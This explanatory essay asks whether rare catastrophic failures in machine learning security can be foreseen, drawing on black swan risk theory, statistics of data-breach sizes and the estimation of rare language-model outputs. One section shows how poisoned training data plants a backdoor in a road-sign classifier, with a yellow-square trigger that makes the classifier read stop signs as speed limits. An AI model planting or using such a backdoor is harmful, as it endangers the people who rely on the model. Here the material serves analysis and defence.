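# Whether rare catastrophic failures in machine learning security can be foreseen

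## What a black swan means in risk analysis and in machine learning security

In risk analysis, a black swan is an extreme event that surprises people, given what they knew and believed beforehand. The name comes from the black swans that the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found in Australia in 1697. Until then, Europeans had believed that all swans were white. Writers on risk now use the name for market crashes, oil-well blowouts, terrorist attacks and new diseases. They disagree about how many events deserve the name, whether anyone can estimate their probability, and what to do about them.

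Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can make systems that learn from data misbehave, and how to stop them. Rare failures matter a great deal in this field because a model may pass every test its makers run and still fail on one input in a million, or on the one kind of input an attacker picked in advance. Whether people can foresee such failures depends on who is surprised and what a forecast is supposed to provide, two questions that risk analysts have long argued about.

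### Taleb's three criteria and the turkey

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, popularized the term. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, he sets three criteria for a black swan. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And people explain it only afterwards, in ways that make it seem predictable. Taleb also counts events that are not disasters, such as the spread of the Internet.

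Taleb's best-known illustration, which he graphs in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), is a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Every day adds to its statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the evening before the slaughter, even though the butcher has known the date all along.

So the same event can be a black swan for one observer and routine for another. In a footnote to the prologue, Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers of his work make, and notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 surprised the victims but not the perpetrators. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, he again defines black swans through "the eyes of a given observer". Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) make the same point about the bird in *Dragons, black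 swans and decisions*. They note that the inhabitants of Australia were not surprised by black swans but were surprised by the arrival of tall white people.

In security the observer matters even more, because one of the observers is an opponent who, unlike a storm, may change course in response to a good forecast. Taleb argues that what a defender knows may lose its value once the enemy knows that the defender knows it. If the authorities had taken the September 11 plot seriously on September 10, he writes, airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors and that attack would not have happened, though something else might have.

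The third criterion, that people explain the event after the fact, is the weakest. Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, object that people, and historians above all, do this for practically every event, so it hardly distinguishes black swans. The criterion is more useful as a caution about evidence. After a break-in, someone can usually find a memo that warned of it, but the memo shows little unless we also know how many similar memos warned of break-ins that never happened. Ale and colleagues make a related point about warnings when they ask whether thousands of books about fire-breathing dragons would justify building an "Anti-Dragon Defense Shield".

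### Aven's three types

Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger who works on the foundations of risk analysis, defines a black swan as a surprising extreme event relative to one's knowledge and beliefs, so whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015), he divides such events into unknown unknowns, unknown knowns, and events that people judged too improbable to matter, because each type calls for different measures. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry report to which Aven was a key contributor, uses the example of a man who drinks every day from a water container that one day holds poison to illustrate the types.

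An unknown unknown is an event that no one anywhere had thought of. The association's example is a new type of virus. A counterpart in security would be an attack that reads a bank's encryption keys through a physical side effect of its processors that no scientist had described.

An unknown known is something that one group doesn't know but others do. John never considered poison, although other people knew that such a container could hold it. Ale and colleagues classify the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an unknown known because technicians and managers failed to communicate about how the rubber O-ring seals of its booster rockets behaved in the cold. A security example would be a firm that runs a software library with a serious flaw. Specialists have discussed the flaw in public for months, but nobody at the firm has read the discussion.

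In the remaining type, people thought of the event but dismissed it. For example, an analyst lists the poisons that might get into the container, rules one out using physical arguments, and then finds that the real conditions differed from those the analyst had assumed. In security, a team might ask whether a trusted volunteer who maintains its software could be hostile, judge the chance to be close to zero, and move on.

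Whoever carries out an attack knows about it, so strictly speaking, the only unknown unknowns are accidents and flaws that nobody has found yet. Ale and colleagues say that asking around or doing research can resolve many unknown knowns, but this doesn't help when only the attacker has the knowledge.

Mistaken confidence can also come from good-faith testing. According to the association's report, experts accepted until around 1960 that natural gas cannot explode in the open air, and experiments supported this view. But those experiments had used too little gas. Trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open if the cloud is big enough.

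A grey swan is a rare, extreme event that people know to be possible and can model at least roughly. The clearest example is the association's "perfect storm", in which three familiar weather systems meet. This seldom happens, but experts can still work out how often waves will reach a given height, and builders of offshore platforms design for such waves. A grey swan differs from an event that somebody merely judged negligible in the strength of the knowledge behind its probability, which the number alone does not show. The report compares a probability of 0.5 for heads on a coin toss with a probability of 0.5 for a possible terrorist attack.

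A type of event can be foreseeable even when the specific way it happens is a black swan. Any risk analysis of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig before the 2010 disaster would obviously have included a blowout. The combination of failures was unforeseen: the crew misjudged pressure tests and missed fluid entering the well, the diverter could not divert the gas, and the cutting valve failed to seal the well.

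A risk that is negligible in a single case can also become significant over many cases. The association gives the hypothetical example of an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at a given installation. Across 100 installations, the chance of such an accident is about 1 in 100. Ale and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, where a crash risk of 1 in 5 million per flight still means several crashes a year, because airlines make about 37 million flights a year.

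### Whether anyone can compute the odds

Taleb told Congress that nobody can measure the risk of rare events, mathematically or empirically. This is a stronger claim than saying that such events are hard to predict.

Taleb first argues that the larger and rarer an event is, the less data there is about it. To establish the frequency of something that happens once in 1,000 days, an analyst needs perhaps 3,000 days of records; for something that happens once in 5,000 days, 15,000 or more. Such records seldom exist, so the analyst has to rely on a theory about the shape of the distribution. This leads to what Taleb calls the inverse problem, in which many distributions fit the same past observations but differ in the region where nobody has observed anything.

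A 2009 paper that he attached to the testimony shows how few observations an estimate can depend on. For dozens of prices and interest rates, he raised every daily change to the fourth power, a standard step in measuring how extreme a series is, and calculated the largest day's share of the total. For 10,000 days drawn from a bell curve, that share would be about 0.006. It was 0.79 for the S&P 500 share index over 56 years and 0.94 for silver over 46 years. The fourth power exaggerates large changes by design, so 0.79 is not the day's share of the market's actual movement, but an analyst whose records missed that day would still get a completely different estimate. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

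Taleb limits the verdict to the "fourth quadrant" of his title, where the tails are heavy and the decision depends on the size of the loss, not just whether it occurs. There he advises people to change their exposure so that errors do less harm, instead of trying to improve the forecast. He also thinks a bad number does more harm than no number, because people rely on figures they know to be worthless. In one experiment he cites, German judges rolled dice before sentencing, and those who rolled high gave sentences 50% longer.

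In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford, complains that people in industry and government use the two metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before they manage the risk. She also defines a black swan much more narrowly. According to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), Stanford University's account of her paper, she holds that a true black swan is an event that no one could imagine because no one had known anything like it. She considers such events extremely rare, and AIDS is one of the very few she accepts.

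She separates the two metaphors because they stand for different kinds of uncertainty. Black swans stand for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more information. Perfect storms stand for aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and remains no matter how much we learn, as with the next throw of a fair die. Bayesian probability treats a probability as a degree of belief, updated with evidence, and combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number.

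Suppose that a pump comes either from a sound batch, in which 1 in 1,000 fails each year, or from a faulty batch, in which 1 in 10 does, and that an engineer is 95% sure it is from the sound one. The failure rates represent aleatory uncertainty, and the 95% represents epistemic uncertainty. The chance of a failure this year is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%, and more than four fifths of that comes from the batch she considers unlikely. A year without a failure lowers her belief in the faulty batch only from 5% to 4.5%, while a single failure raises it to 84%. Because one precursor or near miss can likewise change a risk estimate more than many years without trouble, monitoring them ranks high among Paté-Cornell's recommendations.

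When a system has no failure record of its own, she analyses its components. She lists what each one does, estimates how it might fail, and calculates which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail. She also accounts for human error, using estimates that draw on how managers train and reward their staff. She has used this approach to study accidents under anaesthesia and the chance that an insurance company will fail.

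Dependences between the parts need particular care. Two backup generators that each fail 1 time in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance of a flood that disables both, joint failure becomes about twenty times more likely. Paté-Cornell says the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of March 2011.

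The method misses failures whose mechanism nobody has thought of, and listing everything imaginable does not solve this. Ale and colleagues recall that analysts once assigned a one-in-a-billion chance to a mushroom-cloud explosion at a nuclear power plant. Such an explosion is physically impossible, but the analysts included it in case the scientists were wrong. As plants became safer, this impossible event began to dominate the calculated risk.

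### When the reaction does the damage

John Mueller, who works on international security, and Mark Stewart, who works on infrastructure reliability, think Taleb should investigate whether surprising events have extreme impacts rather than make extreme impact part of his definition of a black swan. If only events with extreme impacts count, nobody finds out how many equally surprising events had little effect. Mueller and Stewart therefore select events that were substantially unexpected and gripped the public, which observers can see at the time, and then look at what followed.

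In 1985 terrorists brought down an Air India airliner that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did on September 11. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and the attack had no great long-term consequences. After September 11, the United States invaded Afghanistan, and people who already wanted a war with Iraq used the attacks to press for it. In Japan, the 2011 tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people without provoking an extreme reaction. The reactor accident that followed did provoke an extreme reaction, although by Mueller and Stewart's account it appears to have killed no one.

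They conclude that the harm often comes less from the event than from an excessive response, which then becomes very hard to undo. People mistake an aberration for a sign of what is to come. At the end of 2001, about 40% of Americans worried that they or a relative would become victims of terrorism. That share barely changed in later years, although an American's yearly chance of dying from terrorism was about one in four million.

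The comparisons are suggestive, but Mueller and Stewart chose them by hand, which is a milder version of the selection bias they criticize in Taleb. The absence of a second September 11 is also hard to interpret, because we would expect it both if the attack was an aberration and if some of the precautions worked. Taleb imagines a legislator who forced every airline to fit locked cockpit doors by September 10, 2001. This would have prevented the attack, but the public would have remembered him, if at all, for wasting the airlines' money.

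### Which of these disagreements are about the word

Part of the disagreement about black swans comes from different definitions. Taleb writes that a small number of black swans explain almost everything in our world, while Paté-Cornell can name hardly any. She uses the term only for Aven's unknown unknowns. Taleb uses it for any extreme event that surprised a given observer, which covers all three of Aven's types. Mueller and Stewart note that for years before 2001 people had mused about hijackers flying an airliner into a landmark, and that many believed a 1994 hijacking had been aimed at the Eiffel Tower. September 11 is therefore not a black swan by Paté-Cornell's definition. It still counts for Taleb because it surprised the victims, although his first criterion, that nothing in the past pointed to the possibility, then looks too strong.

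Taleb denies that the financial crisis that began in 2007 was a black swan, arguing that a plane with an incompetent pilot will eventually crash. But he also told Congress that if the crisis had been predictable, central banks, with their thousands of PhDs, would have seen it coming. Mueller and Stewart find his denial puzzling because the timing and extent of the crash surprised people so much. Taleb's two statements are compatible, but only if we distinguish predicting that a fragile system will fail from predicting when it will fail and how badly.

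Taleb and Paté-Cornell really disagree about whether catastrophes give warning. Taleb says that large jumps and crises have no predecessors, whereas Paté-Cornell says that there are usually clues. Part of the disagreement comes from their examples. He argues mostly from market prices, and she argues mostly from power plants and operating theatres, which work by mechanisms that engineers and doctors understand. A computer system under attack has features of both, because engineers built it and can take it apart, but an attacker can read their analysis.

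Taleb and Paté-Cornell also disagree about whether a shaky number should guide a decision, and the Fukushima dates allow a rough test. Two great waves in a little over 1,100 years come to one every five or six centuries, or a chance of about 7% over forty years of operation. Taleb's objection applies here, because with only two events the usual 95% range for that chance runs from about 1% to more than 20%. But even a 1% chance of a nuclear accident is enough for Paté-Cornell to call for better protection. Taleb's advice to build robustly and ignore the odds would have led to the same sea wall. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when money is short and somebody has to choose which of fifty dangers to protect against, because even a poor estimate gives some basis for ranking them and Taleb's advice gives none.

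Taleb complains that people draw overly specific lessons from a shocking event. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the previous German invasion route, and Hitler went around it. Mueller and Stewart complain that people are too quick to expect a wave of similar events after one. A public that fears "another 9/11" makes both errors, because it expects the next attack to look like the last and overestimates how often such attacks happen. Bayes' rule does not support either warning in general, because how far one event should shift belief depends on how likely it was under each rival explanation, as with the pump and its two batches.

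### Surprise in an unchanging world

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose that black swans can also arise in an unchanging environment, because people misperceive both the likelihood of an event and its value. Engineers who try to protect learning systems against rare events mostly assume that these events come from change, such as a market shift that makes past data misleading. The paper calls this view incomplete.

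One informal definition of a black swan uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. At each step, an agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to another state with certain probabilities. The process is stationary if the rewards and probabilities stay the same over time. In a stationary process, a black swan is a combination of state and action that people believe is impossible, though it occurs with a small probability, and whose reward they overestimate. One function distorts the rewards and another distorts the probabilities, as in prospect theory, the psychological account of how people choose under risk.

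Lee and colleagues prove that in a one-step decision, or in a process with only two states, a distorted perception of the world leads to the same course of action as an accurate one. With three states and two steps, they prove that it can lead to a different one, even when people perceive every reward correctly. From this they infer that the gap widens as the surroundings grow more complex and the planning horizon longer. That is plausible, but proving that some bad cases exist does not establish it.

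Their examples are less convincing than the theorems. They write that Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours, and that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time. But a bank depends on its lenders' willingness to lend, so a change in perception is a change in its surroundings. They also cite people who pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10. Such people seem to give a rare loss too much weight, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires.

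Taleb had already traced black swans to "epistemic limitations (or distortions)", and Aven's events of negligible probability largely overlap with this idea. Lee and colleagues add the mathematics and insist that black swans can occur even in a static setting. The second point applies well to machine learning, because a trained model is a large file of numbers that stays the same unless somebody retrains or edits it. An unchanged model that fails badly on some rare input in its third year of use would have failed on that input on the first day.

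### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately plants in a model or program. It appears only in response to an input or condition the attacker chose, called the trigger.

An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into categories. In this example, developers train one to recognise road signs, using 50,000 labelled photographs, many of them from the web. An attacker has slipped 500 pictures of stop signs into this set, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Training adjusts the numbers in the model until its answers match the labels. The model can label ordinary stop signs correctly from their shape and lettering, but only the yellow square distinguishes the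 500 doctored ones, so it also learns to label stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit".

The makers then test the classifier on 10,000 new photographs, none of which shows a stop sign with a yellow square. It gets 97% right, as a clean model would. Later the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, and in a car that relies on the model, the model classifies the sign as a speed limit.

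The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model shows the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker tries the square sticker on 200 stop signs and the model classifies 192 of them as speed limit signs, the rate is 96%. The rate doesn't measure how often the failure will happen in traffic, which depends on how often somebody puts the sticker on a sign. Cars running this model could go ten years without an accident of this kind and then have a dozen in one afternoon.

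Besides poisoning, someone with access to the finished model file could insert a backdoor by changing its weights directly. However the backdoor was inserted, its category in Aven's scheme depends on what the observer knows and believes. It does not surprise the attacker. For a buyer who has never heard of backdoors, it is an unknown known, because researchers already know about them. For a buyer who has heard of them but thought them too far-fetched to check for, it is an event judged to have negligible probability.

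### What a forecast can state

People who say that they saw a failure coming may mean very different things, and the yellow square helps to tell them apart.

Someone may have forecast that a kind of failure will occur, for example that somebody will eventually release a poisoned sign classifier. Such a forecast needs only a mechanism that works and a person with a motive, and it is nearly impossible to refute because it has no deadline. Its usefulness depends on how closely it describes the mechanism. A warning that someone may poison the training photographs is more useful than a warning that AI systems will fail in unexpected ways, because it gives a defender something to inspect.

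A forecast of how often a failure will occur is more demanding. It might state that 1 in 1,000 sign classifiers on a public website has a backdoor, or that a certain model misreads 1 stop sign in 100,000. Counting enough cases can prove such a claim wrong, and Taleb's arithmetic about sample sizes applies to it in full. Attackers make the forecast even harder because their behavior can change in response to what is published, unlike the rate at which a pump wears out. An attacker who reads that nobody checks sign classifiers may start targeting them.

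Hardly anyone claims to forecast exactly which failure will occur and when, for example that a particular model will fail at a particular junction in March. Paté-Cornell writes that quantifying a risk is meant to support decisions about accidents and does not allow anybody to predict them. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of the textbook AI Safety Book, likewise concedes that evidence is lacking on when rare extreme events will come and what precise form they will take, though people can prepare to respond. The old waves on the Japanese coast supported a forecast of the kind of disaster and a very rough forecast of its frequency, but not a forecast of its date.

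Detecting a flaw that is already present differs from all of these tasks because it requires no prediction. A particular classifier either already contains a backdoor or does not, and an investigator can look for one by examining the numbers in the classifier's file or by trying out thousands of possible stickers. The US research programme TrojAI set out to develop this sort of search. A detector may work well even if nobody knows how many poisoned models are in circulation, and knowing that number may not be enough to identify one.

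The frequency of backdoors affects how likely an alarm is to be genuine. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of the backdoored models but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are genuine.

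## How the size of cyber losses is distributed

Forecasting how often a failure will occur requires data on past cases, and data breaches are among the better documented failures in security. Since the early 2000s, volunteers and non-profit groups have compiled lists of breaches from press reports and official notices. Most entries give the number of personal records exposed, such as card numbers, passwords or medical files. Researchers can use these lists to study whether the largest losses are black swans or grey swans. If they are grey swans, an analyst who had seen only the smaller losses could have roughly estimated the size and frequency of the largest ones.

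### Power-law tails

Several studies describe large breaches with a power law. Above some minimum size x_min, the probability that a breach is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

The survival function gives the share of breaches above a given size. When it follows a power law, the exponent a determines how quickly that share falls as size increases. Breaches above ten times a given size are 100 times rarer than breaches above that size when a = 2, but only about 5 times rarer when a = 0.7.

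The mean breach size is infinite whenever the exponent a is 1 or less. If breaches are grouped into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the one before, then at a = 0.7 each band holds a fifth as many breaches as the one below it. Those breaches are ten times as large, so each band adds twice as much to the mean as the one below, and the total grows without limit. The variance is infinite whenever a is 2 or less, because it depends on squared sizes, which grow a hundredfold from band to band.

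If losses have an infinite mean, the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as cases accumulate, even though each loss is finite. An insurer's average loss therefore depends heavily on how long the insurer has been recording losses.

The largest loss also grows with the number of incidents. The largest of n breaches is typically about x_min × n^(1/a), the size that one breach in n exceeds. Ten times as many incidents therefore multiply the typical largest loss by 10^(1/a), which is about 27 at a = 0.7 and about 3.2 at a = 2. If a is 0.7, an insurer whose worst claim among the first 100 was $1 million should expect a worst claim of around $27 million among the first 1,000. Because more incidents alone tend to produce larger records, a record loss is weak evidence that attackers have become more dangerous.

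### What the breach studies found

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, that came to light between 2000 and November 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same. It was also much the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical organisations. With this exponent, doubling the period multiplies the total number of stolen records by about 2.7, even if the number of breaches per year stays constant.

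They also looked for the cause of the heavy tail. The largest losses rose somewhat faster than an organisation's number of employees, and a few organisations are enormous. After allowing for this, they inferred that once an attacker has broken in, taking many records is hardly more difficult than taking a few.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) had about six more years of data for *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from January 2007 to April 2015. These were fewer than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for over 99% of the stolen records. The exponent had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37, so very large breaches had become a bigger share of the total. Using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, they also estimated that no breach could exceed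 about 200 million records, which would make the mean finite again. They expected this limit to grow by half over five years.

In *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest disputed that breaches were getting worse. They used a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit, which held 4,571 US breaches since 2005, 2,253 of them with a known number of records. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade. Of more than 20 distributions they tried, only the log-normal passed their test of fit. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The distribution has a heavy tail that thins out faster and faster as sizes increase, and its mean and variance are finite.

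Edwards and colleagues used a report by Symantec, a security company, to show how easily people could see a trend where there was none. Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from one breach that was first reported at 200 million records and later at 3.1 million. With the correction, the total still rose 282%. But when Edwards and colleagues simulated ten years of breaches with no trend, 17.6% of the year-to-year changes were increases of that size.

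The studies conflict less than they seem to. Edwards and colleagues fitted one curve to breaches of every size, and they acknowledge that it fits less well above a million records. The median malicious breach in their data exposed only about 3,100. They also pooled attacks by outsiders with theft by insiders. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, separated hacks by outsiders from other breaches, using US data up to September 2017. They found that hacks of more than a million records had become about 19% more frequent each year, while the sizes of other kinds of breach had hardly changed. Pooling all breaches, including lost laptops and misdirected files, could easily hide a trend confined to large hacks, but Edwards and colleagues also found no trend when they looked only at breaches of 500,000 records or more.

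### Beyond the largest observation

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette could not determine statistically whether a log-normal distribution or a power law with a ceiling better fit the sizes of hacks since 2014. This is an example of Taleb's inverse problem, because only 47 of those hacks exceeded a million records, which is too few to show the shape of the tail.

The fitted curves differ enormously beyond the observed sizes. The table gives the forecasts from the three earlier fits for a US breach of 3 billion records. These assume about 40 US breaches a year above 70,000 records for the plain power law and 73 malicious breaches a year of any size for the log-normal.

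| Fitted curve | Expected frequency of a breach of 3 billion records |
|---|---|
| Power law with a = 0.7 (Maillart and Sornette) | Once in about 44 years |
| Log-normal (Edwards and colleagues) | Once in about 1,000 years |
| Power law with a ceiling (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette) | Never |

Uncertainty about each curve widens the range further. Maillart and Sornette's exponent has a margin of 0.1, so their figure could be anywhere from about 15 to about 130 years. Edwards and colleagues' figure falls to about 300 years at the pessimistic ends of their estimates.

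The data that Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette collected in early 2018 already included a breach of this size, at a large web company. It must have become public after the spring of 2015, when the estimated ceiling was 200 million records. Edwards and colleagues had forecast a 16.2% chance of at least one malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years from September 2015, so a new largest breach was no great surprise. But this one was 23 times that size, and their central estimates imply only about a 0.3% chance of a breach that large over those three years.

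The forecast of the running total was also too low. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues used their best-fitting model to forecast that about 3.6 billion records would be breached worldwide from 2007 to the end of 2017. The later data show 14 billion in the United States alone. That count starts two years earlier and includes smaller breaches, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

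The plain power law did best, though a single event is weak evidence for it. Removing the ceiling from the 2015 model would not have fixed it. With its exponent of 0.37, the model would then predict more than one breach of 3 billion records worldwide each year.

A list of the largest databases would have been a simpler way to see that the ceiling was too low, and would have given a better limit than the 50 largest breaches did, because a thief can take no more from a company in one go than the company stores. In the same paper, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette warned that the ceiling might not hold, because extreme value theory cannot detect a kind of event that has not yet happened, and they pointed out that Facebook held data on 1.4 billion people. The later data include a hack of 1 billion records dated 2014, within the period of the earlier study. Either nobody had reported it by April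 2015 or the earlier databases did not count it.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette then made their own forecast for the last six months of 2018. The median was 0.5 billion hacked records in the United States, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. Their account of the outcome is contradictory, because it gives a total of about 4.5 billion so far and calls this close to the median. If 4.5 billion is right, the outcome was nine times the median and not far below the level that had a 10% chance of being exceeded under the model. This does not refute the forecast, but the forecast range was so wide that hardly any outcome would have. The wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it also limits the forecast's use to an insurer who has to set a price.

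### From records to money

Insurers and companies care about the cost of a breach, which doesn't rise in proportion to the number of records lost. The health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records in 2015. At the 2014 average of $201 per record calculated by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, the breach would cost $16 billion. Edwards and colleagues also tried a formula in which cost rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76, which gives about $2.1 billion. In press reports collected by Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, breaches of more than 50 million records cost $1 to $5 per record, which would be $80 million to $400 million for Anthem's.

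Converting breach sizes to costs also changes the tail. If sizes follow a power law with exponent a, and cost rises as the size to the power c, then costs follow a power law with exponent a/c. For a = 0.7 and c = 0.76, the exponent for costs is 0.92, and the mean is still infinite. But Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette also cite an estimate of c = 0.3 from a study that included larger breaches. The exponent is then 2.3, and the mean and variance are finite. So whether an insurer could average the financial risk from the same thefts over many customers depends on the relationship between size and cost, which researchers have measured mostly from private data. The calculation also ignores differences in cost between breaches of the same size, which can be fivefold.

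Rough estimates suggest that smaller breaches account for a larger share of the money lost than of the records breached. Breaches below 100,000 records cost the US an estimated $42 billion or so a year, and larger ones about $10 billion. Both figures depend on assumed averages of $150 per record for the small breaches and $5 for the large, so better data could change which group costs more.

### Dragon-kings

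All these forecasts treat the largest breach as an ordinary breach that happened to grow large. Didier Sornette, a co-author of three of the studies above, has argued that this is wrong in many other systems. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he uses the name "dragon-kings" for extreme events that lie beyond the power law of smaller events because a different mechanism produced them. For example, Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which he attributes to centuries of centralized government. When a composite material breaks under load, the final rupture releases many times more energy than any of the small cracks before it.

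His clearest example is a stock market that falls 10% on each of three days in a row. A one-day fall of 10% happens about once in 1,000 trading days. If the days were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once every 4 million years. But crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades, because each day's losses help to cause the next day's, which statistics on single days don't show.

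The theory suggests that some crashes could be predicted. A crash that is just a small fall that failed to stop looks like any other fall at the start, but if a crash comes from a gradual process, such as investors copying one another with borrowed money, an observer can watch it build. *Prediction* (2010) therefore presents dragon-kings as a direct rebuttal of the black swan view. According to *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), its author's research group issued advance warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in the Chinese stock market. These successes are hard to judge without knowing how many warnings were not followed by a crash.

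This may not apply to data breaches, since Sornette's own paper places losses from identity theft among the plain power laws, not the dragon-kings. Maillart and Sornette's inference also counts against early warning, because if taking a million records is hardly more difficult than taking a thousand, the two thefts may look alike until the end. They do differ in the size of the victim's database, which is visible long before any attack.

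A failure of a supplier that thousands of firms share is a better candidate. It would link losses that are normally separate, much as panic links the losses on different days of a crash. The insurance market Lloyd's has modelled a hack of a cloud provider, a company that stores data and runs software for many others. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette mention scenarios of this kind that would cost more than 1% of the affected region's yearly output. None had occurred when they wrote in 2019, and they considered the frequency deeply uncertain. A curve fitted to thefts from single organisations provides very little information about such failures.

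One proposal is to collect data on near misses, as Paté-Cornell does for other technologies. The 2011 tsunami also struck Fukushima Daini, a nuclear plant near the one that melted down, but Daini kept one external power line and avoided a complete blackout. A database that lists only losses above some amount would omit this case, even though it shows how little separated the two plants. Databases of cyber losses often have such a threshold, and companies seem to report attacks that almost succeeded less often than accidental data exposures.

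### Risk assessment with a heavy tail

A common form of risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of an incident by its average cost. When losses are heavy-tailed, this usually gives too low a figure. *Toward Risk Assessment of Large-Impact and Rare Events* (Hole and Netland, 2010) addresses this problem for information systems. Suppose that 1 incident in 1,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost $10,000 each, so the true average is about $110,000. An analyst with records of 200 incidents has an 82% chance of having seen no large one, and would then estimate the average at $10,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If the records do contain a large incident, the estimate will be about $510,000 or more, which is far too high. The method is right on average, but most people who use it will underestimate the risk.

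In *High-consequence Risk with Low Likelihood*, a chapter of a textbook on cyber-risk, Refsdal et al. (2015) argue that a risk assessment organizes what people connected with a system already know, including things nobody has written down. It can therefore uncover grey swans but has little chance of uncovering black ones, for which they recommend general contingency plans. To find grey swans, they suggest interviewing people in different roles and running separate searches that start from the assets, the known threats and the known weaknesses.

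The two criticisms concern different failures. In the made-up case, the analyst could know that $100 million losses occur and still get the average wrong, whereas Refsdal et al. are concerned with incidents missing from the list altogether. The breach of 3 billion records is a failure of the first kind, because anyone could have named the event in 2015 but its probability was hard to estimate. For such cases, Refsdal et al. advise giving decision makers an upper and a lower bound. Here the bounds would run from once in 15 years to never, which would at least show how uncertain the curves left the probability.

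They also count many zero-day vulnerabilities as grey swans. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. Nobody can predict exactly what the next one will be, but serious flaws have turned up even in mature, well-tested software, so a company can plan for zero-days in general.

Some security practitioners think zero-days get too much attention. They argue that common misconfigurations and old attacks cause far more break-ins, and that a system that withstands known attacks is also safer against unknown ones. Counting break-ins can't settle this, because a tenth of the breaches can account for nearly all the stolen records. In Wheatley and colleagues' data from 2019, US firms lost 10.4 billion records, 7.9 billion of them to hacks by outsiders and 1.8 billion to accidental disclosure. But the hacks include both old and new methods.

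Maillart and Sornette's inference partly supports the practitioners. If an intruder can take a large database about as easily as a small one, closing the ordinary ways in will prevent some of the largest thefts too. It will not stop an intruder who finds a new way in, and for that case the 2015 paper by Wheatley and colleagues suggests that big organisations decentralize their computer systems. Whichever curve is right, a company that splits a billion records evenly among ten systems limits a single theft to about 100 million records, provided the systems share no passwords or software that would let one break-in open them all.

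## Predicting rare harmful outputs from small tests

Researchers who study data breaches have to wait for breaches to happen, but the developer of a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a query, can produce its own data by sending the model as many test queries as it can afford. However, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. At that volume, a harmful answer that occurs once in ten million queries occurs hundreds of times a day, and the tests have almost certainly missed it.

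### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of all queries. If a tester picks n queries at random, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so the result is still compatible with 1,000 failures in a million queries.

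A clean test record is also compatible with a failure rate of zero, and more testing narrows the range of possible rates slowly. A developer who wants a bound of one in a billion needs 3 billion clean tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem "low probability estimation" in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that when the failure rate is far below 1/n, the share of failures among n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

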